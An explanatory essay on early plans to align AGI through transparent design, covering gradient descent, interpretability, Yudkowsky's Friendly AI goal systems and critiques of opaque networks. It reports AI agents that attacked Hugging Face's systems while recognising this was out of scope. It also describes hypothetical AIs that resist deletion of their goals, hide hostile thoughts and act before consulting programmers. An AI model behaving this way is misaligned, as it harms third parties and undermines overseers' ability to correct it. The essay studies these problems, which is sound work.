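# The early plan to align AGI by designing it transparently, and how deep learning ended it

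## Designed programs, trained networks, and what it means to understand an AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and also the field that studies this problem. The first alignment researchers, from about 2000, expected the makers of AGI to build it from a theory of how thinking works, so that they would know what it believed and could choose what it wanted. AI companies instead built very capable systems through deep learning, which means training large neural networks on large amounts of data. Nobody can yet examine such a network and fully understand how it works.

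The word "general" distinguishes AGI from programs that are good at only one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play checkers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, compare such programs to bees, which build hives but never dams, whereas a human who watches bees and beavers can learn to build both. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been drawing up designs for a safe AGI since about 2000, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defined AGI as having at least the range and level of skill of a well-educated adult, and proposed measuring it with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. Companies have begun to claim the label. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026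 that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could qualify, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Alignment is separate from ability. In July 2026 OpenAI gave a group of AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools, a benchmark to solve, and they attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, instead. In written reasoning that investigators later read, one agent described the attack as "outside intended scope" and ended, as Axios reports, with "We should continue." The agents had more than enough skill, and at least one of them had correctly recognized what its makers wanted but did not act on it.

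### Writing a rule and finding a weight

To make a program calculate taxi fares at $3 a mile, a programmer writes "multiply the miles by 3", and anyone who opens the file can see the rule. Symbolic AI, the older tradition also called "good old-fashioned AI", applied the same method to reasoning. People wrote down rules and logical statements, and the program drew conclusions from them.

Now suppose nobody knows the tariff, but the company has records of past rides. The programmer writes "fare = w × miles" and leaves the number w, the weight, open. Gradient descent is a procedure for finding it by repeated small corrections. Start with the guess w = 1 and take the record of a 2-mile ride that cost $6. The model predicts 1 × 2 = 2, so it is off by 4, and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of that error, meaning how fast it changes as w changes:

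2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16

The slope is negative, so a larger w would reduce the error. The procedure therefore moves w against the slope, by a small fraction of it that practitioners call the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05:

new w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The prediction is now 3.6, and the squared error has dropped from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28. Each step on this record removes 40% of the remaining distance to 3, so the weight approaches the tariff although nobody typed it in. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would overshoot, taking w to 5.8 and raising the squared error to 31.36, and every further step would increase the error. For a model this small, a line of algebra shows which rates will work. On this record, they are the rates between 0 and 0.25.

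A neural network has the same ingredients in much larger numbers. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, passes the sum through a simple curve and sends the output on. Gradient descent computes a slope for every weight and adjusts all the weights slightly, repeating this over many examples. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines in class. The trained network is harder to understand. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the inside of a modern system as vast matrices of billions of numbers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown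 more than they are built", because people choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms that do the thinking emerge from these.

Neural networks can also be designed. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates programs written in a special-purpose language into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Language models can now write weights too. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network for the video game Breakout whose weights Astra wrote directly. Its first layer calculates where the ball will land relative to the paddle, its second moves the paddle there, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Ordinary code still works better for this, since every model in the study scored higher with programs than with networks. The difference between designed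 and trained systems is therefore how the weights got their values. Astra chose the Breakout network's weights for a reason, while a trained network has its weights only because they helped lower the error.

### Three things "transparent" can mean

People who call neural networks opaque may mean quite different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated the transparency of a whole model from that of its parts and that of its training algorithm. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of a particular run on particular hardware and data, and finds no necessary connection between them. For AGI, the useful distinction is between knowing why the method works, reading what the system believes and wants, and predicting how it will behave.

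People can know the steps of a method without knowing why it works. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) says that anyone can write down gradient descent, but practitioners choose settings such as the learning rate largely by rule of thumb. For linear models, which multiply each input by one weight and add up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning in 2016, and the situation has not changed much in the ten years since. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges that the field found its training methods mostly by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. But it argues that a theory is on its way, and points to simplified networks whose learning mathematicians can already solve completely.

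Reading a system means examining its insides to find out what information it acts on and what outcomes it selects its actions to bring about. The taxi model is easy to read because w = 3 is a tariff. Lipton describes a looser standard, under which every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and a stricter one, under which a person could work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time. Even a single weight can mislead, though. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, since old people are more likely both to be vaccinated and to get flu. Large networks are harder still to read. Lillicrap and Kording note that researchers can compute and inspect anything they like inside a trained network and still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Agents that write out their reasoning in English, like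 those in the Hugging Face attack, can be read in a sense, but what they write may not match what the network computes. Axios quotes Google DeepMind on its search for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state".

Foresight is the most practical of the three. Bostrom and Yudkowsky list predictability separately from transparency, and compare it to the legal principle that judges follow precedent. Tying future rulings to past ones lets people sign contracts knowing how a court will treat them.

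None of these guarantees the others. Suppose a bank fits a linear model to customer data it bought from a seller who had removed the labels from the ten thousand columns. The theory of fitting linear models is complete when there are enough records. But nobody can say what column 4,017 measures, and no proof shows that the model will work for next year's customers, who may differ from last year's.

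A system can also be readable without being explainable or predictable. Genetic programming, which Creel describes, runs a large pool of programs on a task, keeps those that perform best, swaps and mutates their parts, and repeats. The resulting programs are often too long to follow, but one could consist of five short rules for trading shares. Anyone could read those rules, but the person who bred the program couldn't explain why they make money. Nor could that person predict what the program will do next month, because its trades depend on future prices.

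A tester can also predict a network's behavior without having a theory of it or being able to read its weights. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible combinations of inputs, so the tester can run them all and record the outputs. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With 300, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

### The lender that never saw race

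Bostrom and Yudkowsky open their chapter with a case that shows why readability matters. A bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the bank's approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test of ten real applicants whom a separate panel of human judges rated equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

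If the algorithm is a decision tree, an auditor can inspect it to see why an applicant was rejected. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and each application follows one path through it. The tree might reject an applicant whose income is more than four times the repayments and who has missed no payments in the last two years, because the applicant has lived in one of forty listed postal districts. If the auditor finds that those districts are poor, this matches the explanation Bostrom and Yudkowsky have in mind, that the algorithm uses the addresses of people who were born or once lived in poverty-stricken areas.

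If, hypothetically, 60 of every 100 qualified black applicants have lived in such a district, compared with 15 of every 100 qualified white applicants, the question turns away qualified black applicants at four times the rate, even though the word "race" appears nowhere in the tree. The auditor can show the question to a court. The bank can delete it, retrain, and check that no other stand-in for race, such as a first name, has replaced it.

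A neural network gives the auditor more data, but the data is harder to interpret. She can copy every weight and record the activity of every unit for each of the ten applicants, but none of those numbers is labeled with what it represents. Training may have spread the influence of an old address over thousands of weights that also carry the influence of job history and length of tenancy. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" the network judges applicants by race.

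The auditor can still learn something by resubmitting a rejected application with a different old address and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, she has shown that the address mattered for that applicant, which might be enough for a court. But she had to think of testing addresses first, and a hundred such trials would not tell her whether some other combination of facts has the same effect for the next applicant. The trials come close to what Lipton calls post-hoc interpretation, which gives useful information about a model's outputs without revealing how the model arrives at them.

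Accuracy figures would not have helped her much either. Lipton cites a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was correct in the hospital records, because doctors had treated the asthmatics more aggressively and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the treatment that made the prediction true. The model's score on past records gives no reason to suspect this problem, but someone who can see that it treats asthma as lowering the risk of death will ask why.

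The tree's advantage depends on its size. A tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million endings. The auditor could still explain any single rejection in twenty steps, but nobody could keep the bank's whole policy in mind. Lipton concludes that deep trees and unwieldy lists of rules can be less transparent than a compact network, so the comparison in the mortgage case holds when the tree is modest in size and the network is large. The credit-scoring company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a simple relative of the linear model. According to Amodei, opaque AI can't be used for mortgage decisions at all, because the law requires those decisions to be explainable.

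### From auditing a lender to trusting an AGI

A mortgage auditor arrives after the harm is done, which is usually good enough because the bank can reconsider. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted an answer about AGI before anyone switched it on. Deep Blue shows the kind of answer they could hope for. Its programmers knew why their method worked, and the rules of chess defined its goal. They could correctly predict that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions, but not how it would respond to a given attack on its king. If the program had been limited to moves they could have supplied themselves, it would have played no better than they did.

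Bostrom and Yudkowsky carry this over to AGI. No one can list the right action for every situation a general system might meet, or test them all, since some will be new to its designers and even to humanity. Engineers are left with checking what the system is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this is an odd position for an engineer, like having no idea how an aeroplane will fly but insisting that it will fly safely. The assurance is reliable only if the checking procedure never passes an unsafe system.

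In this plan, the three kinds of transparency depend on one another. A theory of thinking would tell the makers where in the system its goals lie, so they could write the goals there and read them back later. They could then use the theory and the goals to predict the general direction of the system's behaviour, though not each action. Large trained networks came with none of this transparency. Their makers mostly test them as one would test a person, by setting a task and watching, as Axios puts it. Interpretability research has had to start from the finished network and try to explain it from its weights and internal activity.

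People are not transparent in any of these ways, as Lipton points out, and banks let them approve mortgages. So opacity alone does not prove that a system is dangerous. But a bank knows from long experience with people how loan officers tend to behave, and it can dismiss one who goes wrong. Overseers may not have either advantage with a new kind of mind that may be more capable than they are. The first alignment researchers hoped transparency would substitute for that experience. How much they lost when the field turned to deep learning depends on whether anyone could have built the transparent system they had in mind.

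## The first designs for a Friendly AI, 1998 to 2005

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager with no degree, published his first design for a superhuman AI, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, on the web in 1998. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that later became MIRI, hoping to build such a system soon. He then wrote his two most detailed plans. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out a goal system for what he called a Friendly AI, one that would benefit people and not harm them. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) described the kind of mind that could have such goals.

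### Why the AI had to understand its own code

Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to be a seed AI, which starts out with very little intelligence and becomes smarter by rewriting its own code. A person, by contrast, can learn mathematics but cannot upgrade the brain that does the learning, according to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky later founded.

A small random change to a hand-written program usually makes it crash, so a program that tried to improve itself through such changes would produce mostly broken copies. It would do better if it knew what each part of its code was for. For example, two programs might both compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One calls itself repeatedly to find the earlier numbers, and the other keeps the last two numbers in memory and adds them in a loop. Their code looks quite different, and the second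 program is much faster. Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI a sense for code that would recognize both as the same algorithm, much as people recognize a chess pawn that has tipped to one side. An AI with that sense could replace the slow version with the fast one and know that it had broken nothing. The LessWrong entry adds that neural networks and evolutionary algorithms may have a much harder time improving themselves.

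The AI also needed to understand itself to keep its goals. Yudkowsky imagined a project that copies an AI many times, mutates the copies at random and keeps those that play the best chess. Any feature that didn't help to win at chess would eventually disappear, including a wish to help people. He thought that enough computing power might produce a superintelligence this way, and wrote, "I don't know what it would be." A seed AI could avoid this by checking each planned change against a description of its own goals and rejecting the changes that would damage them. This would work only if the AI had an accurate description of its goals.

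The designers might not get a second try. Yudkowsky thought AI would most likely reach superintelligence extremely fast, and he advised designers to plan for this to happen in weeks or hours, with no room for an error they couldn't undo.

In 2001 he warned designers not to rely on people watching the AI think. In a table of assumptions, he listed "human-observable cognition" among the optimistic ones and told designers to prepare for an AI that could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried. He also listed "self-opaque neural nets" as an optimistic assumption. An AI that cannot read its own goal system can't rewrite it or resist when programmers do, so he treated this kind of opacity as a convenience that designers shouldn't count on.

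### Five levels, two of them written by hand

Yudkowsky blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that a single principle would explain intelligence as a single equation explains many physical events. He gave neural networks as an example, along with logic and evolutionary algorithms. He argued that the brain is a system of many specialized parts that depend on one another, and that a designer would have to find the right parts and make them work together.

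He criticized symbolic AI just as strongly, although its programs look readable. A symbolic program might contain the token "hamburger" and statements connecting it to other tokens, such as "food". If someone replaced every token with a random code, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". The English names had given human readers an understanding that the program lacked.

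His other comparison is with arithmetic. Suppose some engineers don't know how addition works and try to store every sum as a separate fact. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, so a table of all pairs needs about 18 billion billion entries. A processor doesn't need the table because it applies a few rules to the bits of each number. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were similarly storing common sense one fact at a time because they had left out the levels underneath.

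His design has five levels. The lowest is code, which corresponds to neurons in a person, and programmers write it by hand. They also write most of the second level, the sensory modalities. Human vision, for example, detects edges, shading and motion in successive layers. A young AI could start with a much simpler environment, such as billiard balls or a 100-by-100 Go board, and receive exact data about it. Each modality also has to run in reverse, so that the AI can form a mental image from a description.

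The third level consists of concepts, which the AI learns. People learn the concept of a butterfly by seeing some butterflies, noticing what they have in common and storing the pattern. Yudkowsky expected a butterfly concept written by a programmer to be much poorer than a learned one, so he allowed hand-made concepts only as a starter set, which the AI should replace as early as possible.

At the fourth level, the AI combines concepts into thoughts, which it creates as needed and then discards. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smooth edges. To form this image, his mind had to take only the shape from "triangular", turn a flat figure into a solid one, and round off the edges because sharp glass cuts people. He estimated that all this took less than a second, and he could observe almost none of it. At the fifth level, deliberation, the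 AI uses sequences of thoughts to explain, predict and plan.

The makers would understand the AI's design in advance, including how it formed concepts. But the AI would develop much of its knowledge itself, so they wouldn't necessarily know what a given concept contained. Yudkowsky grouped an AI's concepts and memories with neural networks as "non-human-readable material". Under his plan, the makers would know why the method worked, but they would need tools that nobody had built to read much of what the AI believed.

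The design also lacked a central part, a data structure for concepts. The AI had to be able to use a concept to recognize things in the world, combine it with other concepts, and learn it from experience with a realistic amount of computing. Yudkowsky called meeting all three demands at once "the fundamental challenge", but he didn't offer a data structure that met them. He also conceded that neural networks are easier to train than hand-written code, and that a small error usually makes them only slightly worse. He hoped programmers could deliberately build the same tolerance for errors into the AI.

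### A single goal at the top

The goal system distinguishes supergoals, which the AI wants for their own sake, from subgoals, which it wants only because it predicts they will lead to a supergoal. An AI that wants a wet sponge will put the sponge in water if it believes that water wets sponges, but will set it on fire if it believes that fire does. Correcting the false belief corrects the behavior without changing the goal.

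Yudkowsky gives the example of a naive AI whose goal is to hear a loud noise, which is worth 100 points. During a storm, it notices that flashes of light precede loud noises, and it considers whether flashing its monitor would cause one. It is 80% confident that flashes cause noise and expects that, if they do, a flash will work 95% of the time, so a flash is worth 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76 points. Flashing costs only 1 point, so the AI flashes its monitor, but it hears nothing.

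Of 100 possible worlds, the theory was true and a noise followed in 76, and the silence rules these out. That leaves 4 worlds in which the theory is true but the flash failed, and 20 in which the theory is false. The AI's confidence drops to 4 in 24, or about 17%. Another flash uses 1 point and is worth about 16, so the AI tries again. After a second silence, its confidence is about 1% and another flash is worth slightly less than 1 point, so the AI gives up without needing any equivalent of pain or frustration.

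Friendliness would be the AI's only supergoal. The AI would want to improve itself only because a more capable Friendly AI could do people more good. Suppose the programmers want it to work on improving itself now and help individual users later. Yudkowsky thought they should work out why they want this and give the AI that reason, rather than add self-improvement as a second supergoal. The AI could then drop self-improvement as a subgoal if the reason stopped applying.

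Some readers worried that such an AI would lack drives like curiosity. Yudkowsky replied that it could be curious as a means to its goals, provided the programmers told it in advance that curiosity is rarely useful but sometimes extremely useful. If the AI starts out 98% confident that one attempt in a thousand leads to a discovery, its confidence falls to 90% only after 1,694 failures in a row.

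The makers benefit from this design only if they can find the supergoal in the system, find the predictions that connect it to each subgoal, and confirm that nothing else has acquired value of its own. Yudkowsky knew that minds don't have to work this way. Human motives are a tangle of emotions, instincts and stated principles, which he called a "godawful mess".

### What happens when a programmer objects

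A young AI wouldn't know enough to see why curiosity is useful, so the programmers would tell it. It would treat what they typed as evidence, like a reading from a sensor, rather than simply store it as true. It would compare how likely they were to type the claim if it were true with how likely they were to type it if it were false. This would make exaggeration self-defeating. If programmers labeled claims "99% certain" and one in five turned out to be wrong, the AI would learn to read "99%" as 80%.

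This reasoning is circular, as Yudkowsky admitted. The AI trusts the programmers largely because they told it they were reliable. It can test some of their claims, but if it finds an independent reason to distrust the programmers, further assurances from them will not help, because unreliable programmers would also say they were reliable.

He treated the supergoal the same way. Suppose an AI is certain that it has three supergoals, and a programmer wants to delete the third. The AI predicts that if it allows the deletion, its future self will pursue only two of the three things it now wants, so it refuses.

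Yudkowsky's answer was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its description of Friendliness as an uncertain account of something outside itself. He compared this with two simpler designs. If the AI's goal is to satisfy whatever is in its "Friendliness" file, it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easy. If its goal is the exact description now in the file, it has no reason to cheat, but it will also try to stop its makers from changing it. An AI that treats the description as its best guess has no reason to cheat or to resist correction, because editing the guess doesn't change what the guess is about.

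A hypothetical office assistant shows how a correction could change such an AI's mind. The assistant is deciding whether to delete files that nobody has opened for a year. It is 90% confident that doing so is Friendly. If it is right, the deletion is worth 10 points. If it is wrong, because someone needs those files, the deletion costs 30. Leaving the files alone is worth 0. The expected value of deleting them is:

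0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6

The assistant is about to go ahead when a programmer types that the plan is unFriendly. Yudkowsky's own illustrative figures for how an AI might weigh such a message are that programmers object to 90% of unFriendly plans and to only 0.01% of Friendly ones. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the plan is Friendly in 90,000, and the programmer objects in 9 of these. It is unFriendly in 10,000, and she objects in 9,000 of these. Once she has objected, the probability that the plan is Friendly is:

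9 ÷ (9 + 9,000) ≈ 0.1%

The expected value of deleting the files is now:

0.001 × 10 − 0.999 × 30 ≈ −30

The assistant leaves them alone. It had no rule telling it to obey.

These figures also give the assistant a reason to consult the programmer before acting. If it tells her about the plan first and deletes the files only when she doesn't object, the expected value at the outset rises from 6 to about 8.7, because she will catch nine out of ten harmful plans and almost never block a harmless one. An assistant completely certain about its goal would gain nothing by waiting for her, and nothing she typed could change its mind.

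But the outcome depends heavily on what the assistant believes about her. Suppose it decides that she is nervous and objects to half of all harmless plans. Her objection then lowers its confidence only from 90% to 83%. Deleting the files is still worth about 3.3 points, so the assistant deletes them. Its goal is the same, and only its estimate of how often she objects to harmless plans has changed. Anyone checking this system in advance would have to find both the goal and that estimate, and know what the estimate represented.

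Yudkowsky warned that a designer could give the supergoals adjustable strengths, label them "probabilities" in the code, and still end up with an AI whose real goal was to trigger whatever event raised those strengths. In one of his imagined conversations, programmers try to repair a bad goal by adding a higher one. The AI interprets the higher goal as satisfying its programmer, and proposes to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible.

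### Tracing goals to their source, and recording everything

External reference semantics lets the AI correct the content of its goal, but it doesn't cover the case where the programmers designed the goal system itself badly. For this, Yudkowsky proposed "causal validity semantics", in which the AI considers how it came to have its goals. The programmers' intentions led them to type certain things, and what they typed became the AI, with errors possible at each step.

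He illustrates this with an AI typing the word "friendly". A stray "q" appears after the "r", and the AI deletes it because it wasn't part of the plan. In the same way, the AI would treat a programmer's typo, a bug or a badly designed goal system as an accident that made the result differ from what the programmers intended, and would try to restore their intention.

The chain goes back further, to the programmers' beliefs and motives. Yudkowsky proposed the rule that effects cannot be more valid than their causes. If the AI found that its programmers had been lying to it or were deeply deluded, it should doubt everything it had received from them, including its purpose. He considered the rule very powerful but probably flawed, because it gives no basis for the validity of the first link in the chain.

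This is the most demanding part of the design. The AI has to read its own code, know who each part came from, and understand people well enough to tell what they meant from what they typed. Even then it might act too soon. In another conversation, the programmer tells an AI with causal validity semantics to love its mommy and daddy, and it starts turning the universe into copies of them. When he objects, it agrees at once to revise its goals, but adds, "But I already transformed the Midwest while we were talking, sorry." A later version has learned that waiting ten seconds does little harm, so it asks before acting.

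Yudkowsky also considered how people might catch an AI that had gone wrong and was pretending otherwise. His "flight recorder" would run the AI on hardware that always produces the same result from the same inputs, and would store every input with its exact time on media that nobody could alter. Investigators could then reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. An AI could not hide its intentions without deciding to, and the recording would preserve that decision. The AI would have to evade both the tools available at the time and any invented later.

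The recorder is the only part of the design that doesn't require anyone to understand the AI while it is running. Someone must still understand the AI eventually, using tools made without its help. Until then, the investigators are no better off than the mortgage auditor with a neural network. Verifying the AI's whole history would also take as much computing as the AI had used since it began, which for a three-year-old project might mean another three years. Yudkowsky suggested a substitute that needs less computing, in which the AI helps build a subsystem that writes readable summaries of its thoughts. This works only if the AI's wish to hide something shows up in the summaries before the AI can act on it.

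### Goertzel's engineered minds

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and the chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years. He and Cassio Pennachin edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization*. Like Yudkowsky, he thought a general mind would need many cooperating parts, but he was much more willing to start building one. After Webmind closed in 2001, he developed a system called Novamente, and in 2008 he and his colleagues launched an open-source successor, OpenCog.

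These designs store knowledge in a large network of labeled nodes and links. Numbers attached to the nodes and links represent how likely a statement is to be true and how much attention it deserves. Several programs work on this network. For example, one uses logic to draw uncertain conclusions, and another evolves small programs through genetic programming. Goertzel hoped that each would help when another got stuck.

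An engineer could inspect such a system more easily than a large neural network, at least where the nodes stood for familiar things. The bred programs would be harder to follow. Yudkowsky had ruled out breeding programs for his own project. He considered undirected evolution unsafe, and even carefully directed evolution much less safe than an AI that modified itself deliberately.

Goertzel disagreed with the Singularity Institute about how much people had to know before building AGI. In a 2010 essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he rejected the claim that an AGI without a proven safe design would almost certainly destroy humanity. He thought people would learn how to make AGI ethical by building early, limited systems and studying how they behaved. He saw an engineered design as a good thing to experiment on, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the design to give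 people confidence that an AGI would be safe before they ran any experiment that could go badly wrong.

### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky changed his mind about his plans in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls looking back at his AI proposals from 1997 and seeing what they would have done, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He compares them to a gun he had intended to build, load and put to his own head, and adds that never having written the code was no excuse.

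He also criticized himself as he was in 2001, when he had already noticed the problem of Friendly AI. He had said he was accounting for the risk of a fundamental mistake, and had constructed careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, but he hadn't really believed that the project could fail and kill everyone. He had also been reluctant to say that he wasn't ready to write code, because AGI researchers lost status by admitting it. He now thought he should have said that he would not proceed until he knew it was safe.

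In the essay he clearly took back the 1997 proposals and the decision to press on without knowing enough, but he didn't mention *Creating Friendly AI* or *Levels of Organization* by name, or say which parts of the goal architecture were wrong. He kept working on how to design a safe AI, and in 2004 he proposed a new answer to what its goal should refer to, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought about it for longer.

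Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, objected in the comments on the 2008 essay that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He added that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the cautious project was unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good. Both had a point, because waiting gave Yudkowsky time to find his mistakes but didn't slow anyone else down. A harsher critic in the same discussion complained that Yudkowsky's position was never tested. The designs weren't tested either, as nobody ever ran an AI with external reference semantics to see whether it would accept a correction.

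None of these projects produced a working AGI. According to LessWrong's entry on seed AI, organizations including the Singularity Institute and OpenCog have pursued one, but none is known to exist. Yudkowsky's plan for a mind still lacked a way to represent concepts, and the goal system that depended on it used little mathematics beyond elementary probability. He admitted pulling the figures in one example "out of a hat". He also believed that an AI learning from failed actions, like the one flashing its monitor, would make the same choice whether it considered one attempt at a time or planned the whole series in advance. He wrote that he "can't be bothered to prove this result", and offered to print the name of anyone who did. Similar questions about whether an AI's reasoning stays consistent when it considers its own future choices became central to MIRI's mathematical work a decade later.

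## The case against opaque methods, 2006 to 2014

In a June 2006 email, Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't think of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory he had rederived there. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other people's methods, and remarked that it is "far easier to say what is wrong than what is right". He was then drafting a chapter for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. The chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), argues that the AI techniques that worked best were unsuitable for building a safe AGI, but it offers no design for a mind.

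### Bridges, reactors and a million rewrites

The argument begins with the claim that engineers can predict what a system will do if they choose a design they understand. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication, but engineers still build chips that multiply reliably. Likewise, a civil engineer can't say how much an arbitrary heap of steel would carry, but can design a bridge that will certainly carry 30 tons. Some early researchers expected a trained neural network to be intelligent, and Yudkowsky compared them to alchemists, who couldn't explain why their reagents should turn lead into gold and not gold into lead.

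He feared researchers who would pile up algorithms that happened to work, without understanding how the combination worked, and still believe the result would be friendly. He didn't think ignorance was deadly in itself, since people who know they can't build a safe AI can hold off.

Such researchers might plan to add safety later, once they had a working AI to study. Yudkowsky thought they might not have time. He compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number in a reactor is k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 more, then a single improvement produces this many in total:

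1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

Yudkowsky used k for the average number of further improvements that each self-improvement by an AI triggers. If k is 0.9994, the process eventually dies out, but if k is 1.0006, the total number of improvements has no limit. A team could therefore raise k slowly for years and then pass 1 with one small change. Yudkowsky chose these two figures to show how much a tiny difference can matter. He could not calculate k for an AI, though he thought a sharp jump in intelligence was more likely than not.

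After such a jump, the makers couldn't count on being able to watch the AI, rewrite it or control its rewards against its will. The only protection he considered indispensable was building an AI that doesn't want to hurt people. He thought this would take years of work on the design itself, and that nobody could "bolt on" a last-minute invention to a finished system.

The AI would also have to keep its goal while rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an AI that makes a million changes to itself, none of which may be catastrophic. This is a severe requirement. If each change has one chance in a million of corrupting the goal, independently of the others, the probability that the goal survives all of them is:

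(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

To raise this to 99.9%, the makers would have to reduce the risk to one in a billion per change. They couldn't realistically confirm that by testing, because 95% confidence would require about three billion trials without a failure.

Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for something closer to proof. A computer chip carries out its instructions almost perfectly, so an agent's makers might be able to guarantee what the agent was trying to do, including how it would rewrite itself. They also expected the AI to cooperate, because most AIs would avoid changes to their own goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. But an AI can reliably avoid such changes only if it correctly foresees what they will do to it, which is difficult if it can't read its own workings.

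According to the 2008 chapter, neither of the two main learning methods of the time met these demands. Users of a neural network had no idea how it made its decisions, and nobody could easily make it less opaque, because researchers had refined neural networks for decades without considering Friendly AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky had considered opacity convenient when it kept an AI from rewriting its own goals, but in the chapter he was concerned that it also kept the AI's makers from reading those goals.

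Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs, had a different problem. It usually produces code that does what its users want in the situations they tested, but the code "may also do something else on the side". For example, a team might breed a program to sort lists of names and test it only on lists without repeats. A program that sorts correctly but deletes repeated names would pass every test. An AI that rewrote itself this way could pick up another such fault in each generation, and one of them might damage its goal.

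Yudkowsky most feared what he called "the nightmare scenario", in which people could combine mature, powerful and publicly available techniques into an AI, but couldn't use them to build a Friendly AI "without redoing the last three decades of AI work from scratch". He compared this with the Y2K problem, in which programmers had saved space by storing only the last two digits of each year, and their successors had to repair the programs at great expense before 2000. He also expected faster computers to make the nightmare more likely, because extra computing power reduces how much people need to understand to build an AI, but doesn't help comparably with making it Friendly. Natural selection was the extreme case of building intelligence without understanding, since it produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error.

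In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument that AGI needed a proven safe design, so he had to piece one together himself. Some of the premises are much stronger than others. The need to preserve a goal exactly depends on the AI rewriting itself repeatedly, which a network that people train once and then leave alone doesn't do. The objection to opacity applies even to that network, because its goal may have been wrong from the start. Yudkowsky said only that the best techniques were incompatible with the requirements of Friendly AI "as I currently see them".

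### The tanks and the weather

Yudkowsky retold an old story to show how a trained system can have the wrong goal without anyone noticing. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then classified the other 100 photos perfectly. The researchers gave it to the Pentagon, which soon returned it, complaining that the network did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

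The researchers in the story followed textbook practice by holding back half of their photos to check that the network hadn't just memorized the other half. The network got all 100 held-back photos right, which would happen about once in 10³⁰ attempts by guessing, so it had clearly learned something real. But all of the tank photos were cloudy and none of the others were, so more photos from the same days would not have shown whether the network was detecting tanks or clouds. If half of the Pentagon's tank photos and half of its forest photos showed clouds, a weather detector would be right half the time.

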